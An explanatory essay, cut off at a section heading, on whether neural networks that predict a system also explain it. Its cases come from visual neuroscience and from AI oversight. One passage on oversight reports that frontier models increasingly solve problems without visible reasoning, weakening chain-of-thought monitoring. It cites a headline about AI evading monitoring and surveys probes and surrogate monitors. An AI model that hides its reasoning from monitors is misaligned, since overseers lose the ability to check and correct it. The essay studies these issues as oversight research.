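# Prediction and explanation when one neural network models another for AI oversight

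## What does it mean for one neural network to predict or explain another system?

A deep neural network is a computer program built from many simple units in layers. Each unit computes a number from the numbers it receives from earlier units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network performs some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a text. Scientists also use trained networks to model other systems, as when neuroscientists use them to predict brain activity. People who oversee AI systems try to find out what the systems do and why, and they increasingly use one network to predict or describe another.

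In both fields, researchers judge such a model largely by how well it predicts. Whether a good prediction is also an explanation is a separate question that depends partly on how one defines explanation.

### One method, two kinds of system

The Algonauts Project, a public contest in predicting brain activity, is an example from neuroscience. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest. The organisers gave contestants recordings of four people who watched almost 80 hours of film and television in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in the blood. They kept some recordings back for contestants to predict. Their baseline model extracts features of the picture, sound and dialogue and maps them onto the responses of 1,000 brain regions.

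In many studies of this kind the features are a network's activations. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer while processing an input. A linear mapping turns that list into a predicted brain response by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the numbers in the activation. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to make the predictions as close as possible to the recordings. They deliberately keep the mapping this simple. It can reweight what the network has already computed but can compute little itself, so a good fit is mostly due to the network.

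A mapping with thousands of weights can also fit chance patterns in the data, so researchers use held-out prediction, which tests the model on data that nobody used to fit it. Algonauts contestants fit their models on six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films, then predict the brain responses to season seven. When the features are a network's activations, the score measures neural predictivity, which is how well the activations predict recorded brain responses after a fitted linear mapping. Brain-Score is the best-known benchmark that ranks networks this way.

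The Algonauts baseline reached an average correlation of 0.20 on season seven, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It reached 0.09 on films unlike the training material. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases researchers use to fit or test a model and the cases they later apply it to. Gifford and colleagues chose the contest's winners solely by their scores under such a shift, partly because these scores can distinguish models that perform similarly on familiar material.

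The same logic applies when the target is an AI system instead of a brain. The overseer gives the target model many inputs and records its outputs or activations. A second network learns to predict or reconstruct those records, and the overseer tests it on inputs not used in training. An AI system is much easier to study this way than a brain. Brain scans are blurred and noisy, and a brain never responds in quite the same way twice. An overseer with full access to the target model can read every activation exactly, rerun the same input, and change any number inside the network to see what happens.

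Researchers often score numerical predictions by the fraction of variance explained (FVE). This is one minus the ratio of the predictions' total squared error to the total squared error of always guessing the mean. An FVE of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. Suppose a unit in the target model takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four inputs, and a second network predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. Always guessing the mean, 5, gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which total 20. The second network's squared errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which total 2, so its FVE is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. For a whole activation, which is a list of numbers, researchers add up the squared errors over every number in it.

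FVE is stricter than correlation. If the second network had predicted 12, 14, 16 and 18, its correlation with the true values would be 1, because the predictions rise and fall in step with them, but its FVE would be 1 − 400/20 = −19. A predictor that correlates with a signal at 0.20 cannot have an FVE above 0.04, no matter how its output is rescaled. The Algonauts baseline's low score is better than it looks, because it is an average over the whole brain and noise in the recordings makes a perfect score impossible.

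The word "explained" in FVE is a statistical term, so a high FVE does not by itself show that one system explains another in the ordinary sense. Even as a measure of prediction, FVE needs to be compared with a control baseline, which is the score of a predictor that lacks the information or structure thought to account for the prediction. For example, if the loudness of the soundtrack alone predicted a brain region's activity as well as a speech network's activations did, the network's score would not be evidence that the region processes speech.

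### What counts as an explanation

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, trace much of the dispute over deep neural networks (DNNs) as brain models to unstated differences about what explanation is. Modern discussion of explanation starts with the philosopher Carl Hempel, who treats an explanation as an argument in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. The premises state particular facts and at least one law of nature, and the conclusion, which describes the event, follows from them by deduction. Hempel gives the example of Galileo's work on cannon fire. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon shoots farthest when raised to 45 degrees. Galileo derived this from laws of motion, and so showed why it had to be expected. He also derived from them that shots fired at angles equally far above and below 45 degrees have equal ranges, which perhaps nobody had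 observed.

On Hempel's view, explanation and prediction share one logical form. An astronomer who derives an eclipse from the laws of mechanics before it happens has predicted it, and one who runs the same derivation afterwards has explained it. Hempel defends the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he calls the converse, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, "open to question". For instance, measurements may give excellent grounds for expecting a metal's electrical resistance to rise with its temperature, without any hint of why it does. So even Hempel, the philosopher best known for linking the two, does not conclude that something explains a phenomenon just because it predicts it.

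The textbook example of prediction without explanation is the barometer, which Thompson borrows from the philosopher David Kaplan in *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence*. A falling barometer predicts a storm well but does not explain it, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Another of Thompson's examples is closer to what networks do. Johann Balmer found a formula by trial and error that fitted the four visible lines in the light given off by hydrogen. The formula then correctly predicted further lines outside the visible range, so it passed a held-out test under something like a distribution shift. Yet nothing in it had a physical interpretation, and it gave no reason why hydrogen emits those lines. Thompson calls the opposing view, that a model explains something by describing and predicting it well, predictivism, and thinks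 its defenders need to answer such cases.

The prediction-explanation gap is the difference between forecasting what a system does and correctly saying what produces it. An account can satisfy Hempel's criteria for explanation and still leave this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a flagpole and its shadow. One can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but one can equally deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Both deductions satisfy Hempel's criteria, but only the first seems to explain anything. The usual reason given is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse.

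According to the philosopher Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanistic account, an explanation of an event traces the causal processes and interactions that lead up to it, or describes those that make it up. The second task usually matters more in neuroscience. An explanation of the nerve impulse, for example, describes the ion channels in the cell membrane and the currents that flow through them. A mechanism, in this sense, consists of the parts of a system and the causal relations among them that produce its behaviour. A network that matches the outputs of a brain or another network therefore doesn't explain it in this way unless it also gets some of those parts and relations right.

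A closely related account, which the philosopher James Woodward has done the most to develop, ties explanation to intervention. On this account, an explanation is information that correctly answers questions about what would happen if things were different. One tests it by intervening, which means deliberately changing part of the system and checking whether its behaviour changes as it should if the explanation is correct. Forcing the barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm. Lengthening the pole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving a lamp doesn't change the pole.

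Interventions are valuable because observation alone often can't distinguish between mechanisms. Suppose that three quantities inside a network, A, B and C, rise and fall together. A might drive B, which then drives C, or B might drive both A and C. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, both arrangements imply the same pattern of statistical dependence: A and C vary together, but the link between them disappears once B is held fixed. This is an example of underdetermination, in which the available data fit several mechanisms equally well. Changing A directly resolves it, because C then changes only if A drives it through B.

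Some philosophers doubt that explanations need causal detail. In Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's minimal-model account, we explain a system's behaviour by showing that it belongs to a class of systems that behave alike despite their differences. For example, very different fluids behave the same way near the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, and physicists explain this by showing that molecular details make no difference there. A network with little physical resemblance to neurons could explain something about the brain in this way. Researchers would have to show that the details it leaves out are irrelevant, and a high prediction score alone does not show that.

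Other accounts of explanation consider the person who receives it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, some cognitive scientists regard an explanation as a kind of mental representation. Philosophers who tie explanation to understanding can accept an inaccurate toy model as explanatory if it gives people insight into how a system is organised. Kaplan and Carl Craver, one of Colaço's co-authors, disagree and hold that a model can explain even if people barely understand it. This disagreement matters for neural networks because a network may represent a system accurately and still baffle its users.

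Gifford and colleagues accept that prediction and explanation do not imply one another, but they describe several ways in which prediction is still useful. An adequate explanation should predict successfully, so failed predictions count against it. Ranking models by how well they predict can suggest which properties make the good ones succeed, and therefore which hypotheses to test. A predictive model can also easily generate simulated responses to any number of new inputs, and researchers can then check the surprising ones in real brains.

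### Five narrower questions

People with different accounts of explanation can agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether a network explains the visual system. Colaço and colleagues, a group of philosophers and neuroscientists, therefore consider this question badly posed. They take no side on it and offer five guidelines for dividing it into smaller questions.

Their first piece of advice is to define "explanation." A critic who requires an accurate account of causal structure will count every mismatch between a network and the brain as a failure, while someone who requires only a gain in understanding may accept many of them.

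A claim that a network explains another system should also specify which aspect of that system it explains. Vision includes the conversion of light into nerve signals, the response profiles of single neurons, colour vision and object recognition, and a network might help explain one of these and be useless for the rest. Similarly, researchers might want to explain why an AI model refused a particular request, why it refuses requests of that type, or how training produced that habit. A network that helps explain one of these may not help with the others at all.

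The third guideline concerns which features of the model one attributes to the system. All models leave things out and include things that are false. Nobody who models the visual system with a network claims that each layer has as many units as the corresponding brain area has neurons, but many claim that the order of the layers matches the order of the areas, and that claim can be wrong. Colaço and colleagues cite an experiment by Sexton and Love, who fed recorded brain activity into a network to see whether it could still categorise images. Activity from early visual areas worked only when the experimenters mapped it to a high layer, which counts against a simple match between successive layers and successive areas. Similarly, an overseer who trains a small network to copy a large one's answers can claim only that the answers match, or can make the stronger claim that the large network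 goes through the same steps, which matching answers don't test.

Models are partial, so it is better to ask how much explanatory information a model contains than whether it explains a system. For example, a habit of eating ultra-processed food partly explains a person's weight. Similarly, a network's layered structure might be informative about the brain even if its learning rule is not.

The last guideline concerns intelligibility, which covers what people must be able to understand and which people must understand it. Colaço and colleagues separate understanding the model from understanding the mapping between the model and the system, either of which may be obscure. They add that intelligibility comes in degrees and changes with training and time, so engineers who work with networks daily find them less mysterious than outsiders do. I think the distinction between model and mapping matters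 for AI oversight in a way that it does not for vision science. When one network describes another in plain English, anyone can read the description, but the process that links the English to the numbers may be as opaque as the network being described.

### Why overseers model other models

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe oversight as including auditing models before release, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Much of this work has relied on the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that recent language models write out before they answer or act. A monitor, often itself a language model, can read that text.

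This source of evidence is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests the most capable models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are in decline. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are declining faster than they had anticipated. For example, with no visible working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to an account of the findings in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

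The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, links better reasoning without written steps to lower perplexity, which means that the underlying model predicts text better before further training. Developers are trying to improve that prediction. The study also names actions and activations as other things an overseer can monitor. But raw activations are long lists of numbers that no person can read unaided, and a capable model takes more actions than people can check, so overseers use other networks to help.

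How much these networks must explain is disputed. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, argues that for most practical purposes an observer only needs to be able to use a model's written reasoning to identify relevant aspects of its actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Nobody would then need to establish that the reasoning is faithful, meaning a true account of how the model reached its answer. The paper's argument also covers activations. If it is right, a good enough predictor may serve many oversight tasks whether or not it also counts as an explanation.

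Overseers use four kinds of network. A behaviour forecaster predicts a target model's outputs without reading its activations, for example by estimating from a request alone whether the target will refuse it. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the target's activations, such as whether the target is processing a false statement. A surrogate is a simpler or more readable network that learns to imitate all or part of the target, so that people can study the imitation instead. An activation reader is a language model that learns to turn the target's activations into text. Researchers can test that text by checking how much of the original activation another network can rebuild from it.

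## Do deep networks that predict brain activity explain the brain?

When a person or a monkey looks at an object, signals from the eye pass through a series of brain areas called the ventral visual stream. Many neurons in V1, the first of these areas in the cortex, respond to edges at particular angles. Later areas include V4 and then inferior temporal cortex (IT), where activity carries information about the object's identity, position and apparent size. Neuroscientists had compact equations that described V1 fairly well, but V4 and IT were much harder to describe.

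### Networks trained only on photographs

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects, without using any brain recordings, and then tested how well each layer predicted neurons' responses to the same images. The networks were convolutional, meaning that each layer applies the same small set of filters at every position in the image. With a fitted linear mapping, layers near the top predicted responses in IT, and intermediate layers predicted responses in V4, as Cao and Yamins recount in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021).

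The fits can be very close. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* describes a later use of the method on macaque recordings, in which the best layer reached a median noise-corrected correlation with held-out responses of 0.95 in V4 and 0.88 in IT. Results varied widely across recording sites.

Several control baselines make this more impressive. According to Cao and Yamins, untrained networks, shallower networks and layers matched to the wrong brain area all predicted less well. So did a predictor given each object's exact category. That predictor should have been hard to beat if IT neurons only signal categories such as "car" or "face", so the trained networks' advantage must come partly from how they get from pixels to a category.

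In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a model's predictions to control neural activity. They fitted a mapping from a network to individual recording sites in macaque V4, then had a computer adjust an image's pixels until the model predicted the response they wanted. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* describes the recordings, which came from three monkeys. The ordinary images were 640 grey-scale pictures of objects on random backgrounds, and the monkeys saw each one dozens of times.

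The experimenters wanted to activate a chosen site more strongly than any ordinary image had, and to activate one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. Grujičić and Illari report in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses* that the images activated the chosen sites as intended. The network also accurately predicted responses to these strange images, so it passed a test under distribution shift.

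Bashivan and colleagues regard this sort of control as one important test of understanding among others. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes such experiments as a step from correlation towards causal evidence. Grujičić and Illari agree that the experiments advance prediction and control but conclude that they do not yet explain object recognition. In their view, explaining it requires dividing the system into parts and its work into operations, and showing which part performs which operation. Experiments so far have assigned operations to parts in contradictory ways, so the mechanism remains underdetermined.

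The experimenters changed the images and left the brain's internal connections alone. A model with quite different internal steps but the same relation between images and responses would have led them to the same images. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the network captures what V4 neurons respond to, but much weaker evidence about how V4 produces those responses.

### A digital twin of mouse visual cortex

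The most impressive predictive model so far was built from recordings of mice. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice as they watched videos. The clips came from action films such as *Mad Max*, because movement strongly activates a mouse's visual system (Bai 2025, *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, a Stanford news article).

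The network has four parts. One uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse could see from its position. Another takes in running speed and pupil size, which are related to how alert the animal is. A large core combines this information with the video and computes visual features. A readout then predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the core's features at one location in the image.

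Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to new mice. For comparison, they trained complete networks on each new mouse alone. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation that noise in the recordings would allow. The models with the shared core reached a median score of 0.65 on new natural videos with less than 30 minutes of data from each mouse. The comparison networks needed more than an hour of data to reach the same score.

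The models also predicted responses to moving dots, noise patterns and other artificial stimuli that were absent from their training. For one of these, a drifting striped patch, 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse were enough for a score above 0.55. Neuroscientists have long used such stimuli to find the edge angle that a neuron responds to best, so Wang and colleagues ran the same measurements on both the mice and the models. For the 11% of neurons that were most selective for orientation in the model, the two estimates of the best angle differed by a median of 4 degrees.

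Wang and colleagues' anatomical result seems to go furthest beyond predicting activity. Each neuron in the model has 512 readout weights, which describe the visual features it responds to. A simple classifier given only these weights identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in with 68% accuracy (chance is 25%), and which of 11 anatomical cell types it belonged to with 32% accuracy (chance is 9%). Wang and colleagues noticed that the classifier might be exploiting the neuron's depth, because recordings get noisier deeper in the brain and the cell types sit at different depths. They compared it with a classifier given only depth, and the weights still added information.

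Other researchers have used the twin to study the brain's wiring. Bai reports that they found neurons are more likely to connect with others that respond to the same kind of stimulus than with those that respond to the same part of the visual field. The predictive model helped them find this fact about the mouse's brain. Andreas Tolias, the study's senior author, told Bai that an accurate model lets researchers run many more experiments and then test the most promising ones in a real brain.

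However, the twin can predict well without working the way the cortex does. One core supplies the features for every visual area, so the model doesn't represent one area sending signals to another. Its fitted quantities can also be hard to interpret. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that the twin places the centres of neurons' receptive fields (the regions of the scene they respond to) closer to the middle of the screen than traditional measurements do. The twin predicts well whether this is an artefact of the network's design or an improvement on the old method, and the paper leaves both possibilities open.

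Studies that rely wholly on the twin inherit this uncertainty. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* says its main limitation is that its conclusions rest on simulated responses instead of direct experiments. It still expresses confidence in them, partly because earlier researchers had confirmed predictions of this type in living animals.

### Why a hard task might force a similar solution

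One argument that networks explain the brain applies better to the 2014 networks than to the digital twin. Cao, a philosopher, and Yamins, one of the neuroscientists behind the 2014 study, start from how surprising that study's result was. They argue that there are vastly more ways to get the responses of V4 neurons wrong than right, so if a network trained only to label photographs gets them right, either this is a huge coincidence or the network and the brain have something important in common.

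Philosophers call this reasoning the no-miracles argument. They usually apply it to whole scientific theories, and still dispute whether it works there. Cao and Yamins compare their version with the discovery of DNA's structure. A model of the molecule predicted a particular pattern of spots on X-ray photographs, and a very different structure would probably not have produced that pattern.

They trace the similarity to the task. Call one task harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. Then the set of systems that solve the harder task fits inside the set that solves the easier one:

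solutions(harder task) ⊆ solutions(easier task)

Almost any network can learn to tell a square from a circle on a grey background, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle and in any light. Two systems that can do the harder task are therefore more likely to resemble each other. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle. It suggests that the ventral stream responds as it does because recognising objects requires it. Biologists reason in the same way about fins, which evolved separately in several lineages because swimming limits which shapes are useful.

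V1 illustrates what the approach can add. The classic description of V1 is a short formula for a set of edge detectors. In a later model, a one-layer network developed similar detectors when trained to transmit images accurately with as little activity as possible. Cao and Yamins report that an early layer of an object-recognition network predicts V1 activity better than either. They conclude that V1 is better understood as an early stage of a system that must eventually recognise objects.

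The formula implies only that the set of solutions does not grow as the task gets harder. Even a small set could contain two very different mechanisms. Cao and Yamins admit that this is a heuristic, not a guarantee. It assumes that the network's task is close to one that shaped the brain, and that the demands of the task, rather than accidents of evolution, determined the brain's solution. They also advise using networks only just large enough for the task, since spare capacity allows more solutions.

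The argument is also much weaker when researchers fit a network directly to neural data, because a good fit is then unsurprising. Cao and Yamins themselves dismiss one such network, which other researchers had fitted to the electrical behaviour of a single neuron, as mere curve-fitting. The digital twin is also fitted to neural data. Its success with anatomy and unfamiliar stimuli is surprising in something like the way Cao and Yamins require, but its success with natural videos is not. Wang and colleagues note that models trained on neural data are now overtaking models trained on tasks, so this defence applies least to the models that increasingly predict best.

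### Mapping a network onto a brain

A defender also has to say what it would mean for a network with no cells or chemistry to describe the brain's mechanism. The usual standard, from Kaplan and Craver, requires a model's variables to correspond to parts and activities of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations between those parts. Networks seem to fail this standard because no single unit corresponds to a single neuron.

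In the other of their two papers titled *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins reply that neurons in two monkeys don't correspond one to one either. Yet neuroscientists happily speak of "V4" in both animals. They can do so because activity in one animal's V4 predicts activity in the other's after some transformation, which researchers often take to be linear:

response of neuron i in monkey T ≈ Σⱼ aⱼᵢ × (response of neuron j in monkey S)

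Cao and Yamins propose that whatever type of transformation relates one animal to another should also relate the model to an animal. They also require the model to be runnable, meaning it takes in images and produces the behaviour.

Some models fail this standard. Mathematicians have proved that a network with one enormous hidden layer can approximate whatever a deep network computes. Such a network could match the behaviour, but mapping its single layer onto a sequence of brain areas would take a far more complicated transformation than mapping one monkey's brain onto another's.

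This proposal assumes that if two systems' response patterns match area by area, their parts also have matching causal roles. Kaplan and Craver's standard explicitly includes causal relations, and a linear mapping fitted to recordings doesn't test them. The mapping shows that a layer and a brain area contain similar information. Finding out whether they use it in the same way requires interventions.

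The philosopher Emily Sullivan defends opaque models on different grounds in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon limits how much we learn from it more than the model's complexity does. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. Colaço and colleagues count Sullivan's argument among the defences of networks as "minimal models", which can inform us about a system while leaving out most of its detail.

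Sullivan's argument assumes that researchers can establish the link between a model and what it represents without first understanding everything inside the model. This is plausible, since people learned a lot from thermometers before they had a theory of heat. But the argument doesn't settle whether deep networks explain vision, because the critics question the link between the network and the brain.

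### Benchmarks and controlled experiments

The best-known criticism comes from Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), whose *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* disputes the common claim that deep networks are the best models of human object recognition. That claim rests largely on how accurately networks classify photographs and how well they predict people's errors and brain responses. Bowers and colleagues object that these tests show how well a model predicts without showing why. They want researchers to test whether models account for "experiments that manipulate independent variables designed to test hypotheses" instead of seeking the best predictions.

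In ordinary photographs, for example, a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat. A network that relied on fur and a person who relied on shape would give the same answers, and a benchmark of such photographs would score them as alike, however many photographs it included. An experimenter can separate the two cues by giving a cat's outline the skin of an elephant. If the person then labels the image "cat" and the network labels it "elephant", they rely on different features.

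The journal published 29 commentaries on the article, some of which support it. *Neural networks, AI, and the goals of modeling* (2023) criticises researchers for conflating networks' power to predict with their power to explain. Slagter (2023) argues that the usual approach of feeding images to an untrained network treats perception as passive, whereas people's goals and expectations guide what they see.

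The most important replies accept that current networks fail many psychological tests but draw a different conclusion. The commentary *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* treats networks as a language for stating many different hypotheses. If one network relies on texture, that counts against that network only, and researchers can build another with different training or connections. *Let's move forward* argues that a scientific understanding of vision requires models that can take any image as input, and a common scheme for evaluating them. Many psychological theories can't handle arbitrary images, so they make no predictions for most of them. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree that networks often miss known features of perception. They recommend testing networks on tasks closer to those for which vision evolved, such as understanding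 scenes and preparing actions.

I find the "language" reply convincing as a defence of the research programme. But if deep networks are a language, one network's success doesn't confirm "deep learning" as a theory of vision any more than another's failure refutes it, so each network needs its own evidence.

In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues agree with most commentators that networks will be important for modelling vision, but they still disagree about what models are for and how to compare them with people. They also think hype has encouraged many unjustified claims.

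Measurement can settle part of such a disagreement, as a later exchange shows. Malhotra and Bowers argued in 2024 that networks predict IT largely because both the networks and IT respond to the backgrounds of images, which would suggest that the scores have little to do with recognising objects. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reply that IT carries information about features other than an object's category. They argue that a model of IT should therefore reproduce some of this information, and should be judged against how much of it one brain shares with another.

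### Does accuracy cost understanding?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2020) that as models of neurons' responses get more accurate, scientists understand less from them. This worry would remain even if networks passed every psychological test.

Chirimuuta borrows the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. A simple model of a visual neuron meets this criterion, because anyone who knows the model can say that more light in the region that excites the neuron will increase its response. An oracle that always gave the right number with no indication of how it got it would fail the criterion.

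One of Chirimuuta's case studies is about the motor cortex, which controls movement. An algorithm from the 1980s estimates the direction of an arm movement by giving each neuron a preferred direction and adding up these directions, weighted by how strongly the neurons fire. It makes false assumptions but is easy to understand and works surprisingly well. A recurrent network from 2012 decodes movements more accurately, but the relation it has learned is spread across many connection weights. Chirimuuta adds that writing out the network's equations wouldn't make it much easier to understand, because they would have too many terms.

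This argument is narrower than its title suggests. Chirimuuta applies it to networks that researchers use because they can approximate almost any mathematical function, and sets aside work in which the network is supposed to resemble the anatomy of the ventral stream. It therefore applies more directly to the digital twin than to the networks of 2014. Still, Cao and Yamins concede a similar point about V1, where the object-recognition network is more accurate than the short formula for edge detectors but considerably harder to understand.

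Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, grant that accurate models may be harder to understand but deny that this means a loss of understanding overall. They argue that neuroscientists want to understand phenomena such as vision or movement, and that a model is only a means to that. On their account, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can make rough predictions about it, answer a broad range of questions about it and say how to control it. A model that is hard to understand may still improve all three abilities, especially when combined with evidence from other methods.

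They also separate two reasons why a network is opaque. Training doesn't supply an explanation, and any explanation that researchers later extract may be complicated. Analysis after training can supply the missing explanation. Complexity is harder to overcome, but people often understand complicated things with effort.

The wiring result from the mouse twin supports Crook and Kästner, because people can understand that neurons with similar preferences tend to connect without following the network's millions of calculations. But as Crook and Kästner say themselves, their argument depends on it being feasible to interpret the model. If people could extract only predictions from a network, it would be an oracle, and Chirimuuta's description would fit it. Thompson takes a position between Chirimuuta's and theirs. She treats understanding the phenomenon as the main aim and intelligibility as one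 consideration in pursuing it, and she warns that a preference for simple theories may lead scientists away from the truth if the truth is complicated.

*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that a short theory is useful in practice because scientists can apply its ideas elsewhere. For example, the finding that V1 neurons detect edges gave other scientists the idea of a hierarchy of feature detectors, which they applied to other senses and which inspired convolutional networks. A model that people can run but not summarise is less likely to inspire such work.

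### Comparing a model with a brain as one compares two brains

Some researchers have responded to the criticism by making the predictive tests harder. Any such test has to allow for noise in the recordings, because no model that depends only on the image can predict it. The noise ceiling is the highest score that a perfect model could reach. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the formula for the simple case in which the true response is the same on every trial and researchers average n trials:

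noise ceiling = √[signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n)]

Suppose the signal has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 4, and the animal sees each image four times. The ceiling is √(1/2), or about 0.71. A model that correlates with the averaged recordings at 0.60 reaches about 85% of that ceiling. With 36 repetitions, the ceiling would rise to 0.95.

Researchers never observe the noise-free signal, so they have to estimate the ceiling, often by splitting the trials in half and measuring how well the two halves agree. Maier and colleagues show that existing methods can underestimate the ceiling. One cause is that the true response may change between trials, for instance because the animal's state changes, and some methods count this change as noise. Underestimating the ceiling makes models seem more accurate than they are. If the true ceiling is 0.80 but researchers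 estimate 0.70, a correlation of 0.63 looks like 90% of the maximum when it is really 79%.

Even a perfect noise ceiling doesn't tell us how similar to a brain a model ought to be, because brains differ. Feather and colleagues therefore propose the NeuroAI Turing Test. Alan Turing's original test concerned only whether a machine's behaviour could pass for a person's. Under the new test, a model's internal activity must also be as close to a brain's as one brain's is to another's. For a chosen measure of distance M, one computes two sets of numbers:

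brain-to-brain distances = {M(brain i, brain j), for all i ≠ j}

model-to-brain distances = {M(model, brain i), for all i}

The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A complete model of an animal must also pass for behaviour, while a model of one brain area need only pass for that area.

Some models already come close to this standard. Feather and colleagues report that models of macaque IT reach about 90% of the similarity between animals on common benchmarks, and models of mouse visual cortex do nearly as well. The best models of part of the monkey's frontal cortex fall far short. Feather and colleagues conclude that some classic benchmarks leave little room for improvement and that researchers need harder ones.

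The statistical part of the test is weak when there are few animals. Three monkeys and a symmetric measure give three brain-to-brain distances and three model-to-brain distances. The model's distances can occupy only 20 sets of ranks among the six, so a standard two-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.1. At the usual threshold of 0.05, it could not reject any model. Only the requirement that the model's distances not be systematically larger could then rule out a model.

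The result also depends on the measure of distance, which Feather and colleagues leave to the researcher. A very flexible mapping can make almost anything look similar, while a very strict one can make two monkeys look different. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, try to find the right mapping from data. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between animals as accurately as possible. They then use it to map from model to brain and from brain to model.

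They first tried this on artificial "animals", copies of one network that they had trained from different random starting points. Linear mappings between the same layers worked only moderately well. The reason was the activation function, a fixed curve f that each unit applies to its summed input. Before this step the copies were almost linearly related, and the step disturbed the relation. So Thobani and colleagues undid the curve, applied a linear mapping and put the curve back:

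predicted response = f(A · f⁻¹(source response) + b)

Here A and b are fitted weights and constants. This mapping predicted responses and distinguished the layers better than a linear one. Matching units one by one did worse at both. A flexible seven-layer network predicted about as well as the new mapping but distinguished the layers less clearly.

Thobani and colleagues report that mappings of this kind combine accurate prediction with good separation of brain areas in recordings from mice and humans too. They infer that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting the brain and identifying its mechanism. Their evidence supports a more limited claim, because a mapping that separates V4 from IT may still fail to distinguish two rival accounts of how V4 works. The evidence also doesn't address Chirimuuta's trade-off between accuracy and human understanding, because a model could have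 exactly the right mechanism and still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Thompson suggests that much of this controversy is about what counts as scientific progress, and some of it is. For example, no recording from a monkey could settle whether a description of a pattern of responses that leaves out cells and chemistry describes a mechanism. Chirimuuta ties the value of a model to what scientists can do with it in their heads, but this won't persuade someone who thinks, as Kaplan and Craver do, that a model can explain even if people barely understand it.

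Other disagreements look verbal only because the two sides are asking different questions. Cao and Yamins ask why the ventral stream has the properties it does, and answer that recognising objects requires them. Bowers and colleagues ask which features of an image people use. A network could help answer the first question even if it uses different features from people in many cases.

The remaining disagreements are factual, and some are quite tractable. Researchers can train networks of many designs on the same hard task and measure whether they converge. They can also run a network through a classic psychological experiment and compare its answers with people's. Cao and Yamins say that nobody had yet recorded enough neurons under the same conditions to establish whether animals' responses are linearly related, but that a large enough dataset would settle the question. Whether people can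 learn to interpret large networks is also partly a factual question, but answering it may take decades.

The most important factual question about the gap between prediction and explanation is how often models with high prediction scores have the wrong mechanism. Nobody knows the brain's mechanism in advance, so researchers can study this question much more easily by having models predict an artificial network whose workings they already know.

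## How can a model predict well and still have the wrong mechanism?

A model can predict well with the wrong mechanism in two main ways. It may track a confound, something that merely accompanies whatever the target system responds to, and so predict well only while the two occur together. The data may also underdetermine the mechanism, meaning that several mechanisms fit and the model has a different one from the target. Well-chosen inputs can expose a confound, but two different mechanisms may give the same output for every input. Researchers then have to look inside the system or intervene on it.

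### A confound in numbers

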